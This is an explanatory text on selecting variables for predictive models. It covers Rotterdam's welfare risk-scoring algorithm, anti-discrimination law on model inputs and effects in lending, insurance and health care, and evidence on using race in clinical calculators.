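Once the target is settled, developers can list the variables that might help predict it. For each one, they should write down where it comes from, who recorded it and why, and whether it is a fact or an opinion. They should also ask whether the person being judged can change or correct it, and would expect it to be used this way. The 315 variables in Rotterdam's model show why the answers matter.

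The variables came from two of the city's own systems, one for paying benefits and one for helping people return to work. A list built from existing databases may leave out the variables that matter most. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, found no variables for the amount and duration of benefits or for whether recipients met the legal conditions. In the register, however, the Municipality of Rotterdam mentions the amount of the benefit and writes that the model did not process age or health status. But the list of variables that a city alderman published in 2021 ranks age first and includes physical and psychological problems. A complete list lets outsiders find such contradictions, which a general description can hide.

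Caseworkers recorded much of the information to help people find jobs. Fifty-four of the variables, or 17%, were their subjective assessments, such as how well someone could "convince and influence" others. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes would be used to calculate a risk score. A caseworker's impression is much harder for a recipient to disprove than an incorrect date.

People can avoid missing an appointment, but they cannot change their age or when they had their first child. Apart from missed appointments, van Schie and colleagues found almost no variables about behavior. Some variables that raised the score recorded good reasons for missing an appointment or being out of work, such as illness or caring for a relative.

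People's expectations about how their information will be used matter most when they share it to get help. A woman who tells her caseworker about a breakup or depression does not expect it to make her a fraud suspect. *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, lists the length of a person's last romantic relationship and whether the person played sports among the algorithm's inputs.

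### How records became numbers

Converting records into numbers for a model can change what they mean. Rotterdam coded caseworkers' comments as 1 if the field contained any text and 0 if it was blank, so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows desire to achieve results." Lighthouse Reports found that caseworkers wrote fewer comments about the attitude of people with poor Dutch. For one test profile, a migrant worker, the missing comments slightly raised the score.

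Another variable gave each of 265 languages a number. About half of the people in the data had the code 0, and they were over-represented among those with high scores, even though the city did not know what the code meant. A decision tree that treats number codes as quantities also groups languages whose codes are close together. One solution is a separate yes-or-no variable for each category, which Rotterdam used for city districts.

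An inventory should therefore describe both the original record and the number the model receives. The model used only whether the caseworker wrote anything about attitude, which the label "caseworker's comment on attitude" does not make clear.

### Which attributes raised the scores

The model did not include race, ethnicity or place of birth, but about 20 of its variables concerned language. To find out how much these and other attributes mattered, Lighthouse Reports obtained the model through freedom-of-information requests. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included it in the code of a file of charts.

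To test gender, for example, the journalists made two copies of the data, with everyone listed as a man in one and as a woman in the other. They left everything else unchanged and ran both copies through the model. They counted a person as flagged if the score was above the cutoff for the top 10% in the original data.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Poor instead of good Dutch on all the language variables | 2.2 times as likely to be flagged |
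| Dutch language requirement not passed, instead of passed 720 days ago | more than 1.5 times as likely |
| Woman instead of man | 1.25 times as likely |
| Younger instead of older | average score up to 0.109 higher |
| Migrant mother instead of single Dutch man | more than 5 times as likely |

The journalists also compared the real people in the data, which sometimes gave different results from changing a single variable. Real parents were about twice as likely to be flagged as people without children. But when the journalists made everyone a parent of one child, the flagged share was only 1.09 times the normal level. Most of the gap came from other variables that differ between parents and non-parents, such as relationship history. For gender, other variables partly offset the effect. Changing gender alone made a difference of almost 0.02, but real women scored only 0.01 higher than men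 on average.

Small effects of individual variables can add up. The Pulitzer Center article starts with a typical 30-year-old man from Rotterdam, who ranks 16,815th out of 30,000, where a higher number means greater risk. Making him a woman adds 4,542 places, having two children adds 2,134, being single after a long relationship adds 3,267, and struggling to pay bills adds 1,959. The final rank is 28,717, above the 27,000 mark where investigations become likely.

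These tests show what changed the scores, but not whether the scores were wrong. The city did not release the outcomes of the investigations, so the journalists could not compare error rates or check whether the flagged groups broke the rules more often. Some of the invented people also had unlikely combinations of attributes. The city accepted the overall findings and had reached similar conclusions in its own tests.

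### A long list or a short one

The main argument for a long list is accuracy. A model with more variables also relies less on any single crude one. If a city used only age and district, every young person in a poor district would look equally risky. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that extra information generally helps if the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by random error, but they use a hospital example to show that it can hurt when the error is systematic.

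Rotterdam gained little from its long list of variables. By the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% more accurate than random selection. If that refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, about 32 in 100 would find one, instead of 21 with random selection. Many variables added almost nothing to the predictions, including intimate facts that the city processed about thousands of people. On a scale where age scores 100, van Schie and colleagues report 1.10 for whether a person was married and 0.45 for the number of past unmarried partners.

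A short list protects privacy and makes decisions easier to contest. Few people could check 315 entries about themselves, let alone follow them through the model's 500 decision trees. A short list is also easier to search for proxies. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's audit office, warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results. The city changed its variables four times. In 2021 it removed sex but kept the mother's age at her first child's birth, which can still reveal that a person is a woman. It later abandoned an attempt to develop a better model because it could not rule out that variables such as language skills reflected people's origin.

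The case for a short list of variables is stronger for decisions like Rotterdam's. Even where thin records are a reason to add variables, as in lending, each added variable should bring a measurable gain that justifies the intrusion.

### A completed inventory

An independent committee later judged Rotterdam's variables one by one (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*). It accepted age, missed appointments, reminders to supply information, participation in work programs, type of household and a rule on shared living costs. It rejected others, including postal code, gender, low literacy, number of children, visits to a psychologist, assertiveness and professional appearance. It would allow more variables if the reviews were meant to help people rather than catch them.

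The inventory below is for a city that wants to find and correct wrong welfare payments. The target is whether a review finds that a payment was too high or too low by more than a set amount. The training data come only from randomly chosen reviews, so tips and past suspicions do not shape them. The decisions mostly follow the committee's, but those on age and relationship length are new.

| Variable | Who recorded it, and why | Fact or opinion | Can the person change or correct it? | Would they expect this use? | Decision |
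|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments without a valid reason | City staff, to manage appointments | Fact, if staff record reasons consistently | Yes | Probably | Keep for testing |
| Reminders to supply documents | Benefits office, to complete the file | Fact | Yes | Yes | Keep for testing |
| Age | Benefits office, to establish entitlement | Fact | Only if the record is wrong | Perhaps not | Wait for better data |
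| Dutch language requirement passed | Benefits office, to enforce the requirement | Fact | Only with time and study | No | Drop: likely proxy for origin |
| Professional appearance | Caseworker, to help with job applications | Opinion | Hard to dispute | No | Drop |
| Length of current relationship | Benefits office, to record the household | Fact, but often hard to date | Only if the record is wrong | No | Drop: too intrusive |

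The committee's approval of age depends on data that Rotterdam did not have. The training data included only 52 people under 27, too few for the model to learn reliably how often young recipients receive wrong payments. The city would need to review more randomly selected young recipients before it could test whether age belongs in the model.

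## What the law says about which variables may be used

A variable that passes an inventory like the one above may still be illegal to use, depending on the sector and the country. In most US states, car insurers may base premiums on sex, but no US lender may base interest rates on it. In the European Union, insurers may not base prices on sex either. Some laws ban specific inputs, while others regulate a model's effects on groups or require organizations to examine and justify their inputs.

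### Bans on particular inputs

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which dates from the 1970s, forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance. Lawyers call this disparate treatment. On the usual reading, a lender commits disparate treatment if it uses race or sex as an input to a model, even if the attribute makes the predictions more accurate. If women default less often than men with the same income, a lender still cannot offer them a lower rate.

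Age is a partial exception. Regulation B, the federal regulation that implements the act, lets lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system as long as it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. In *The Input Fallacy*, the legal scholar Gillis (2022) doubts that a lender using machine learning could ever show that it meets this condition, because the algorithm sets its own weights and the weight on age may not reflect how much age contributes to a score.

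A ban on an input is easy to follow and easy to check. A bank can delete a column from a dataset, whereas a loan officer who meets an applicant cannot help noticing the person's race. Because people notice race, California requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from files with race removed. In 2019 a man complained that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender." New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination. The bank's reply addresses disparate treatment, but it does not show whether women in general got lower limits than men with similar finances.

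The EU's best-known ban on an input variable, the ban on using sex to set insurance premiums, came from a court ruling. A 2004 directive prohibited the practice but let member states exempt insurers where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the exemption. In 2011 the EU Court of Justice ruled that an exemption with no end date contradicted the directive's aim of equal treatment, and struck it down from December 21, 2012. Insurers could then no longer give young women a discount on car insurance on the grounds that they have fewer accidents than young men.

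Under the European Commission's guidelines on the *Test-Achats* ruling, insurers may still use variables that correlate with sex if those variables are risk factors in their own right. For example, insurers may charge more for cars with larger engines even if men drive more of them. Insurers may also go on collecting data on customers' sex for purposes such as estimating their total risk, as long as a customer's sex does not change that customer's price.

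### Rules on effects

Discrimination law can also apply to a policy that never mentions a protected attribute. American lawyers call this disparate impact, and European and British lawyers call it indirect discrimination. In both cases, an organization has to justify a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage.

Suppose a lender's model uses how many months an applicant has spent in their current job. Women who have changed jobs after having children score worse, and the lender approves 9 percentage points fewer women than men. In a US case, the person suing must first show that the variable causes the gap. The lender can then defend it by showing that time in a job predicts repayment. The person suing can still win by showing that another variable would serve the lender as well and do less harm. If total months employed over the past five years predicts default equally well and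 cuts the gap to 4 points, the lender will struggle to defend its choice.

The first step can be demanding. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the US Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, but held that a claim based on a statistical gap fails unless the person suing can point to a policy that causes the gap. If a model has hundreds of variables, that person may have to find out which ones produced it. To be justified under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a practice must be "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim," so a small gain in accuracy might not justify a large disadvantage.

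US federal agencies have been withdrawing from disparate-impact rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give enforcement of these rules low priority. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations on recipients of federal funds. The largest change for lenders came in April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) deleted the "effects test" from Regulation B, which it is responsible for, and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The new rule took effect on July 21, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

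The act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex, and the CFPB argues that this phrase does not cover an action's effects, as the accounting firm KPMG (2026) explains. Courts may disagree. In October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association sued to overturn the rule. Rouzer (2026), writing for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, sets out their case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Lenders still deny mortgages to applicants of color more often than to white applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes. The groups argue that discrimination now sometimes takes disguised forms in AI-based products that a ban on only intentional discrimination would miss.

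Lenders still face disparate-impact rules despite the CFPB's change. The Supreme Court's reading of the Fair Housing Act still applies to mortgages, and states have their own laws. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers home lending, employment and housing. A lender that stops testing for group disparities because of the CFPB's change may still lose a case over a mortgage model. For credit cards and car loans, liability depends much more on state law.

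### Duties to examine the inputs

Some regulators require organizations to find sensitive inputs and address them even if no disparity has appeared, but do not ban any variable.

Section 92.210 of the US health department's rules against discrimination in health care, adopted in 2024, covers the tools that hospitals, insurers and other recipients of federal health funding use to support decisions about patients' care. Since May 2025, these organizations have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use variables that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool that does. The section does not ban these variables outright, and age and sex often matter for good medical reasons.

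The hospital model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied harmed Black patients because of its target, which was cost. A search of the inputs for protected attributes would have found age and sex but not this problem. The rule's general ban on discrimination through such tools could still apply, but a hospital that checks only the inputs would probably miss a problem like this.

A 2021 Colorado law covers insurers' use of "external consumer data" from outside sources, such as credit scores, shopping habits, social media activity, education and occupation, and the models that use this data. The state's insurance division wrote detailed rules for life insurers, then extended them to car and health insurers in 2025. Insurers must keep an inventory of these data sources and models, document how they use them, and make senior managers responsible for them.

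Under the Colorado law, a variable also becomes unlawful when it correlates with a protected attribute and leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group that exceeds the variable's reasonable correlation with the insurer's actual losses and costs. Suppose a group's claims cost 5% more than average, but a variable based on shopping habits raises the group's premiums by 20%. The insurer would have trouble explaining the difference. If the variable raised premiums by 5%, it would probably be lawful, even though the group would still pay more.

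Singapore's central bank published its FEAT principles (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency) for banks and insurers in 2018. Under one principle, firms should be able to justify using personal attributes as inputs. Under another, a model may systematically disadvantage a group if the firm can justify the decisions. The principles are not legally binding, and each firm decides what counts as a justification. Their advantage is that they cover personal attributes whether or not a statute protects them, so a bank that wants to use nationality or marital status is expected to give a reason.

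British law has no rule specifically for model inputs, so developers have to work from the Equality Act. The act requires public bodies to consider equality when they make policy, which includes a council's choice of variables for a benefits model. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which regulates the act, has examined LinkedIn's tools for employers to target job advertisements. The announcement of a talk on this work, the ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, lists current employer, education and group membership as neutral-looking attributes that can act as proxies. Targeting by these attributes can steer women toward care or administrative jobs and men toward better-paid technical ones. The announcement gives no figures, so it warns developers what to check but is not evidence of the effect's size.

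*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls the existing law "patchy and confused" and recommends a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee also thinks AI developers can too easily pass liability to the organizations that use their systems. This matters to a council that buys a finished model, because the council answers for the effects of variables it did not choose.

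### Holding protected attributes to test for bias

Developers have difficulty applying these effects rules if they don't know which people belong to which group, and privacy and discrimination laws often discourage organizations from finding out. Regulation B generally bars US lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, but federal law requires them to collect this information for home loans. This is one reason so much research on fair lending uses mortgage data. A credit card company that wants to test its model usually has to estimate race from names and addresses.

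EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other categories. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include those that score people for credit or welfare, to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. It allows them to process the restricted categories when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct such biases and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not suffice. Developers must restrict access to the data, may not pass them on, must delete them once the bias is corrected, and must record why they were needed. Sex and age are not among the restricted categories, so developers need only the ordinary legal grounds to process them.

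The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the act, has delayed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the omnibus had entered into force and that the duties would now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit and welfare, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission's original proposal would also have allowed bias testing with restricted data for systems outside the high-risk list. A developer who wants to rely on this provision needs to check whether the amended act includes it, and on what conditions.

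Legal permission to use a variable for testing a model does not extend to using it as an input. For example, a European lender may hold data on ethnic origin to measure a gap between groups and still be barred from using that data in the model that sets interest rates.

### When a ban prevents a correction

Gillis describes a case in which two groups of applicants are equally able, and able people default less. The lender cannot observe ability, so it uses college attendance instead. Discrimination in admissions has kept many able members of one group out of college, so a missing degree is weaker evidence of low ability in that group.

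In this invented example, groups A and B have 2,000 people each. In each group, half the people are able and default 5% of the time, and the other half default 15% of the time. In group A, 80% of the able people and 20% of the others went to college. In group B, barriers halved those shares to 40% and 10%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Attended college | 1,000 people, 70 default (7%) | 500 people, 35 default (7%) |
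| Did not attend | 1,000 people, 130 default (13%) | 1,500 people, 165 default (11%) |
| Average risk, blind model | 9.4% | 10.6% |
| Average risk, aware model | 10% | 10% |

Both groups default at the same overall rate. A blind model, which does not receive group membership, predicts an 11.8% default risk for everyone without a degree, so it makes group B look riskier than group A. If the lender refuses anyone above 11.5%, it turns away 1,500 people in group B whose actual default rate is 11%. An aware model, which does receive group membership, predicts 11% for those people, so the lender approves them.

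To do so, however, it assigns people without degrees a risk of 13% in group A and 11% in group B. Two applicants with identical records get different decisions because of their group, which the ban on disparate treatment forbids. An applicant from group A could reasonably object that nobody asked whether they had been able to go to college.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. But it added that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity. The case concerned employment,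 but it suggests that a developer takes less legal risk by comparing sets of variables before a model goes into use than by overriding its results afterwards.

A mortgage lenders' trade group now makes a broader version of the argument in its suit against New Jersey, which Romero (2026) describes in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The association says the rule lets someone challenging a lender rely on national or census figures instead of the lender's own applicants, without showing that the gap is large or statistically meaningful. In lending, the association says, the business must also prove that no less discriminatory option existed. It argues that the surest way to avoid liability under such a rule is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled when the suit was reported in early September.

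The association is right about the burden of proof, since nobody can test every possible set of variables. Its claim that lenders are trapped is weaker. In the earlier example, the lender that replaced months in the current job with months employed over five years used data on sex only to compare two neutral variables, and never gave that data to its model. The legal question is whether choosing a variable because it reduces a disparity counts as discrimination. If it does, lenders have almost no lawful way to reduce a disparity on purpose.

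Regulation B allows special purpose credit programs, which lend to people who would otherwise be unlikely to get credit. Lenders could previously design some of these programs for applicants of a particular race or sex, but the CFPB's 2026 rule bars them from using race, color, national origin or sex in this way.

### Gillis's case against regulating inputs

Gillis thinks most of this effort is misdirected. Lawyers have always asked what went into a decision, but *The Input Fallacy* argues that this approach no longer works when an algorithm combines many variables. To demonstrate this, Gillis built an imaginary lender from real mortgage applications that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had collected. The lender trains a machine-learning model on 2,000 applicants with more than 40 variables each, then predicts default for another 2,000. The data do not show who defaulted, so Gillis simulated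 defaults with a model of which applications lenders had rejected, adjusted to match public default statistics.

After an attribute was deleted, the remaining variables could still predict it, with an AUC of 0.84 for whether an applicant was above or below the local median age and 0.9 for marital status. Deleting proxies helped only a little. When Gillis removed race and the ten variables most correlated with it, the gap between the median predicted risks of white and minority applicants shrank but did not close. Part of the shrinkage came from having fewer variables, which pushed everyone's predictions closer together. In an earlier, similar simulation, Gillis and Spiess also found that restricting inputs can have little effect on disparities and can even widen them.

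A third approach is to allow only variables that a regulator has approved in advance. This can make predictions less accurate, as happened when Gillis limited the model to a few traditional variables. Approved lists would probably favor traditional credit records, but in 2010 about 11% of American adults had no credit record and another 8% had too little credit history for a score. Black and Hispanic adults were more likely to lack a score. A lender allowed to consider rent payments might approve some people without scores.

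The simulation supports some of these claims better than others. The results on age and marital status use real data and do not depend on the simulated defaults. They show that a model could reconstruct these attributes, though not that a credit model would. The results on risk gaps are less secure because the simulated defaults are based on past refusals, so the model learns any prejudice in those refusals as part of the "risk". Some of the gap between white and minority applicants could therefore reflect how lenders behaved rather than how borrowers repay. The college example is a separate, constructed case, so it shows only that excluding race can widen a disparity.

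Gillis proposes that regulators test outcomes instead. Before a lender's pricing model prices any real loans, a regulator would run it on a set of hypothetical borrowers that the lender has not seen. The regulator could then check whether borrowers in similar situations get similar prices, and whether disparities are larger or smaller than under the lender's old method. The CFPB once encouraged something like the second comparison. In 2019, the online lender Upstart reported to the CFPB that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16% lower. Those are the company's own results. A comparison with the past is also easy to pass if past lending was unfair, so Gillis suggests making the standard stricter over time.

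The first comparison still requires someone to decide which attributes make two borrowers similar, just as individual fairness requires someone to choose a similarity metric. If the regulator counts every variable that predicts default, no disparity will look unjustified. Gillis accepts that choosing the attributes is a moral decision, but answers that it would at least be explicit and open to revision. The lender could still use other variables, such as rent payments, if they did not create large disparities.

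Outcome tests also leave out some of the reasons people care about inputs. Rotterdam recorded the length of welfare recipients' relationships. Even if that variable had affected every group equally and so passed an outcome test, many people would still consider it private. A ban also gives each applicant a simple assurance that the lender did not deliberately count race against them. Gillis acknowledges that some people value this as a fair procedure, whatever its effect on disparities.

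Input rules and effects rules therefore prohibit different wrongs, and a lender subject to only one kind of rule can still commit the wrong that the other prohibits. Since July 2026, federal regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has kept the ban on inputs but dropped the test of effects. This is nearly the opposite of what Gillis recommends for machine-learning models. Under the regulation, a lender may use a set of variables that reveals race almost perfectly, as long as nobody chose them for that purpose.

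## Whether to include race, sex or another protected attribute

For most US lenders, the law determines whether a model may use race or sex as an input. Hospitals have more freedom, because federal rules require them to look for variables that measure race, sex or age in their tools but don't require them to remove those variables. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. Those who maintain these calculators must choose between a blind model, trained without the attribute, and an aware model, trained with it. Much of the evidence on this choice comes from medicine, and most of that evidence concerns race.

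### The case for leaving the attribute out

A model that uses a protected attribute can treat two people with otherwise identical records differently, and the one who loses out has good reason to object. If a calculator advises against a treatment for a Black woman but recommends it for a white woman with the same test results, its advice to the Black woman depends on the average of a group she did not choose to join.

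Race is also a poor stand-in for biology, but doctors have long used it as one. In the 19th century Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician, tested enslaved people with a spirometer, a device that measures how much air a person can breathe out. He reported that their lung capacity was about 20% lower than white people's and took this as evidence that Black people were suited to slavery. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, describe how later researchers found similar gaps and also called them inborn, without seriously considering malnutrition, poor living conditions or lack of medical care. A 1974 study of asbestos workers reported a gap of 13%, and corrections based on it ended up in spirometer software around the world.

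Doctors who enter a patient's race into a model and see the result change may conclude that the difference is biological. Such beliefs can outlast the rules that relied on them. Until 2025, US guidelines on high blood pressure suggested separate treatment for Black patients, partly because of an idea about salt sensitivity. According to the Undark opinion article *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), some clinicians have still not changed their practice.

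Racial categories are also crude. The main international dataset on lung function combines people into four groups, and at some sites the investigators assigned every participant the same race. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that racial categories differ between countries and change over time, so a weight learned in one place may mean little in another.

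Surveys give little support to another argument for leaving race out, that patients will trust a calculator more without it. Adibi, Sadatsafavi and other researchers surveyed 994 adults in 43 countries, and 75% were comfortable with race or ethnicity as a predictor in clinical calculators. Only 13% agreed that doctors should never use it in clinical decisions. People objected more to the categories. Depending on the calculator, between 22% and 43% did not see themselves in the options.

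### When a variable means different things in two groups

In Gillis's lending example, a missing degree was weaker evidence of low ability in one group than in the other. A variable can also differ in meaning between groups because institutions record one group's information less reliably. "No family history of cancer" may mean that a doctor asked and the patient knew the answer, or that nobody asked. If doctors ask white patients more often than Black patients, the entry is stronger evidence of low risk for white patients. A model that doesn't use race gives the entry a single weight between the two that would suit each group, so the weight is wrong for both.

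*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) tested this by predicting who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. The cancer was slightly more common among Black participants than white participants (1.5% against 1.3%), but fewer Black participants reported a relative with the disease (5.9% against 8.4%). More of them said they did not know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%), which the main analysis counted as no history.

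The blind model used age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. The aware model added two terms:

log odds of cancer = a + bH + cR + dHR + other variables.

H is 1 for people who reported a family history, and R is 1 for Black participants. The odds are the chance of cancer divided by the chance of no cancer, and they nearly equal the risk when the disease is rare. The term cR lets the model give Black participants a higher or lower risk overall. The interaction term dHR lets family history count for more or less among Black participants than among white ones.

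In the blind model, a family history multiplied the odds by 1.26 for everyone. In the aware model, it multiplied them by 1.80 for white participants and by 1.02 for Black participants, which is almost no effect. The table compares people who are alike on the other variables. Within each model, it sets the odds for a white participant with no reported history to 1.

| | Blind model | Aware model |
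|---|---|---|
| White, no reported history | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White, reported history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no reported history | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Black, reported history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The blind model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white ones, and the aware model was better calibrated for both. If a clinic offered extra screening to the half of the participants at highest predicted risk, 66.1% of that half would be Black under the blind model and 74.4% under the aware one. Yet the overall AUC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613, so a developer who compared only AUC would have concluded that race made no difference. Many people have nearly equal risks, so a modest shift in one group's scores can change who falls in the top half without making the whole ranking much more accurate.

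The increase in the Black share of the top half probably comes mainly from a higher cancer rate among Black participants that the other variables do not explain, though Zink and colleagues present the issue as one of data quality. More than 90% of participants reported no family history, and among them the aware model multiplies Black participants' odds by 1.38. Among those who did report one, it ranks Black participants below white ones. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher cancer rate to several causes, including unequal screening, access to care and environment.

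Underreporting also cannot explain the whole difference between the groups in the measured effect of family history. Suppose a family history multiplies the risk by 1.8 in both groups, and twice as many Black participants have one as report it. People with an unreported history would then make up about 6% of the "no history" group and raise its average risk by about 5%. The measured effect would fall from 1.8 to about 1.7, still far above the observed 1.02. Some people may also have reported cancers that their relatives did not have, or other causes may matter more for Black participants. The pattern held when the researchers coded family history in other ways and when they added income, education and insurance. The aware model predicts better whatever the reason, but a clinic needs to know the reason before it tries to solve the problem by taking better family histories.

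### When including race did harm

The best-known harm from including race comes from kidney medicine. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product. Black Americans have higher creatinine on average, and the standard equation's developers assumed that this reflected greater muscle mass. The equation therefore raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16%. Suppose a hospital adds patients to the transplant list when the estimate falls to 20. A white patient with an estimate of 18 joins the list, but a Black patient with the same blood test gets an estimate of about 21 and has to wait.

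Horsfall and colleagues conclude that the correction delayed diagnosis and access to transplants. Like the aware cancer model, the kidney equation treated the same measurement differently for Black patients. But its developers explained the difference with a guess about muscle, and the adjustment made sick people look healthier than they were.

A calculator for women who had previously given birth by cesarean section estimated their chance of a successful vaginal birth. It gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances than white women with the same medical history, so a doctor who relied on it might steer them toward another cesarean. Horsfall and colleagues say that using race led to unequal counseling, and that race-free equations in obstetrics look promising because they can be fairer without losing accuracy.

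In a study of emergency care, adding race to a model changed which patients it flagged for admission without improving the model overall. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) used 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital to predict whether doctors would admit the patient. It compared neural networks trained with and without race, giving the two the same starting weights where possible and averaging the predictions over 50 runs. The AUC was 0.838 without race and 0.839 with it. In the table, sensitivity is the share of admitted patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients sent home whom it does not flag.

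| | Sensitivity without race | Sensitivity with race | Specificity without race | Specificity with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 64.7% | 65.4% | 82.9% | 82.1% |
| Black patients | 53.5% | 43.2% | 88.6% | 92.9% |
| Hispanic patients | 48.9% | 38.9% | 89.9% | 94.3% |

When the researchers shuffled the race labels before making predictions, the shifts between groups nearly disappeared, so the model was responding to race itself.

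The hospital had admitted 43% of white patients, 29% of Black patients and 25% of Hispanic patients. The aware model learned these differences and lowered its predictions for Black and Hispanic patients. Among the 25,073 visits by Black patients in the test data, it missed about 735 more admissions than the blind model but raised about 774 fewer false alarms, which made it slightly more accurate for them when measured against the hospital's own records. The lower predictions are justified if Black patients came in with milder problems. But if doctors sent home Black patients whom they would have admitted had they been white, the model repeats that mistake. The data cannot distinguish these explanations, and they come from one hospital.

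### Why removing race is not neutral

Removing race from an equation still involves an assumption about race, as the equations for lung function show. Doctors interpret a spirometer result by comparing it with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The standard equations of 2012, GLI-2012, also used race, and they gave a lower expected value for a healthy Black person than for a healthy white one. Since 2023 the American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society have recommended GLI-Global, which averages over the four racial groups in the data and gives everyone of the same age, sex and height the same expected value.

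Adibi and Sadatsafavi asked what this average assumes. Part of the gap between Black and white people's lungs may come from harmful conditions such as pollution and dangerous work. A doctor should treat that part as damage. If some of the gap has harmless causes, the expected value should allow for it. They define the share that an equation treats as damage as

φ = (averaged value − value for Black people) / (value for white people − value for Black people).

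The averaged value is the GLI-Global prediction, and the other two come from GLI-2012. If φ is 0, the equation counts the whole gap as harmless, and if φ is 1, as damage. In US survey data, φ was 0.62 for Black adults and 0.39 for Asian adults. These values result from averaging four groups with equal weight, and nobody chose them as estimates of the harm that living conditions do.

In this invented example, GLI-2012 predicts 4.0 liters for a white man and 3.4 for a Black man of the same age and height. A Black patient breathes out 2.9 liters, and his clinic investigates any result below 80% of the predicted value.

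| Share of the gap treated as damage | Expected volume | Patient's result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (race-specific equation) | 3.40 liters | 85% |
| 26% | 3.56 liters | 82% |
| 62% (race-averaged equation) | 3.77 liters | 77% |
| 100% (equation for white people) | 4.00 liters | 73% |

The clinic investigates him under the race-averaged equation but not under the race-specific one. The 26% in the table is from an earlier study by Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others, which attributed 26.3% of the Black-white gap to social conditions. For Asian adults, the figure was 6.6%. If these figures are right, the race-averaged equation overcorrects. But the true share could be higher, because survey data may leave out some conditions, such as the quality of the air someone breathed as a child.

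The better argument for the new equation is based on patients' later risk of death. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite 2012 work by Burney and Hooper, which found that Black and white people with the same lung volume had the same risk. A race-specific equation gives the Black person in such a pair a healthier score, so the same score no longer means the same prognosis. That is a good reason to drop race from equations used in medical care.

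Comparing accuracy alone would not have shown which equation to use. Adibi and Sadatsafavi also tested an absurd equation that predicts the same lung volume for everyone, regardless of age, sex or height. Its scores predicted death within ten years with an AUC of 0.787, against 0.640 for GLI-Global and 0.604 for GLI-2012. It probably predicted death better because older people have smaller lung volumes and die sooner. But it would be useless for deciding whether an 80-year-old's lungs are healthy.

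### What the medical societies decided

By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from four kinds of tools and declined to remove it from two.

| Tool | Decision | Societies |
|---|---|---|
| Lung function | Removed race | American Thoracic Society, European Respiratory Society |
| Kidney function | Removed race | National Kidney Foundation, American Society of Nephrology |
| Heart disease risk | Removed race | American Heart Association |
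| Vaginal birth after cesarean | Removed race | American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists |
| Risk of chest surgery | Kept race | Society of Thoracic Surgeons |
| Risk of bone fracture | Kept race | International Osteoporosis Foundation |

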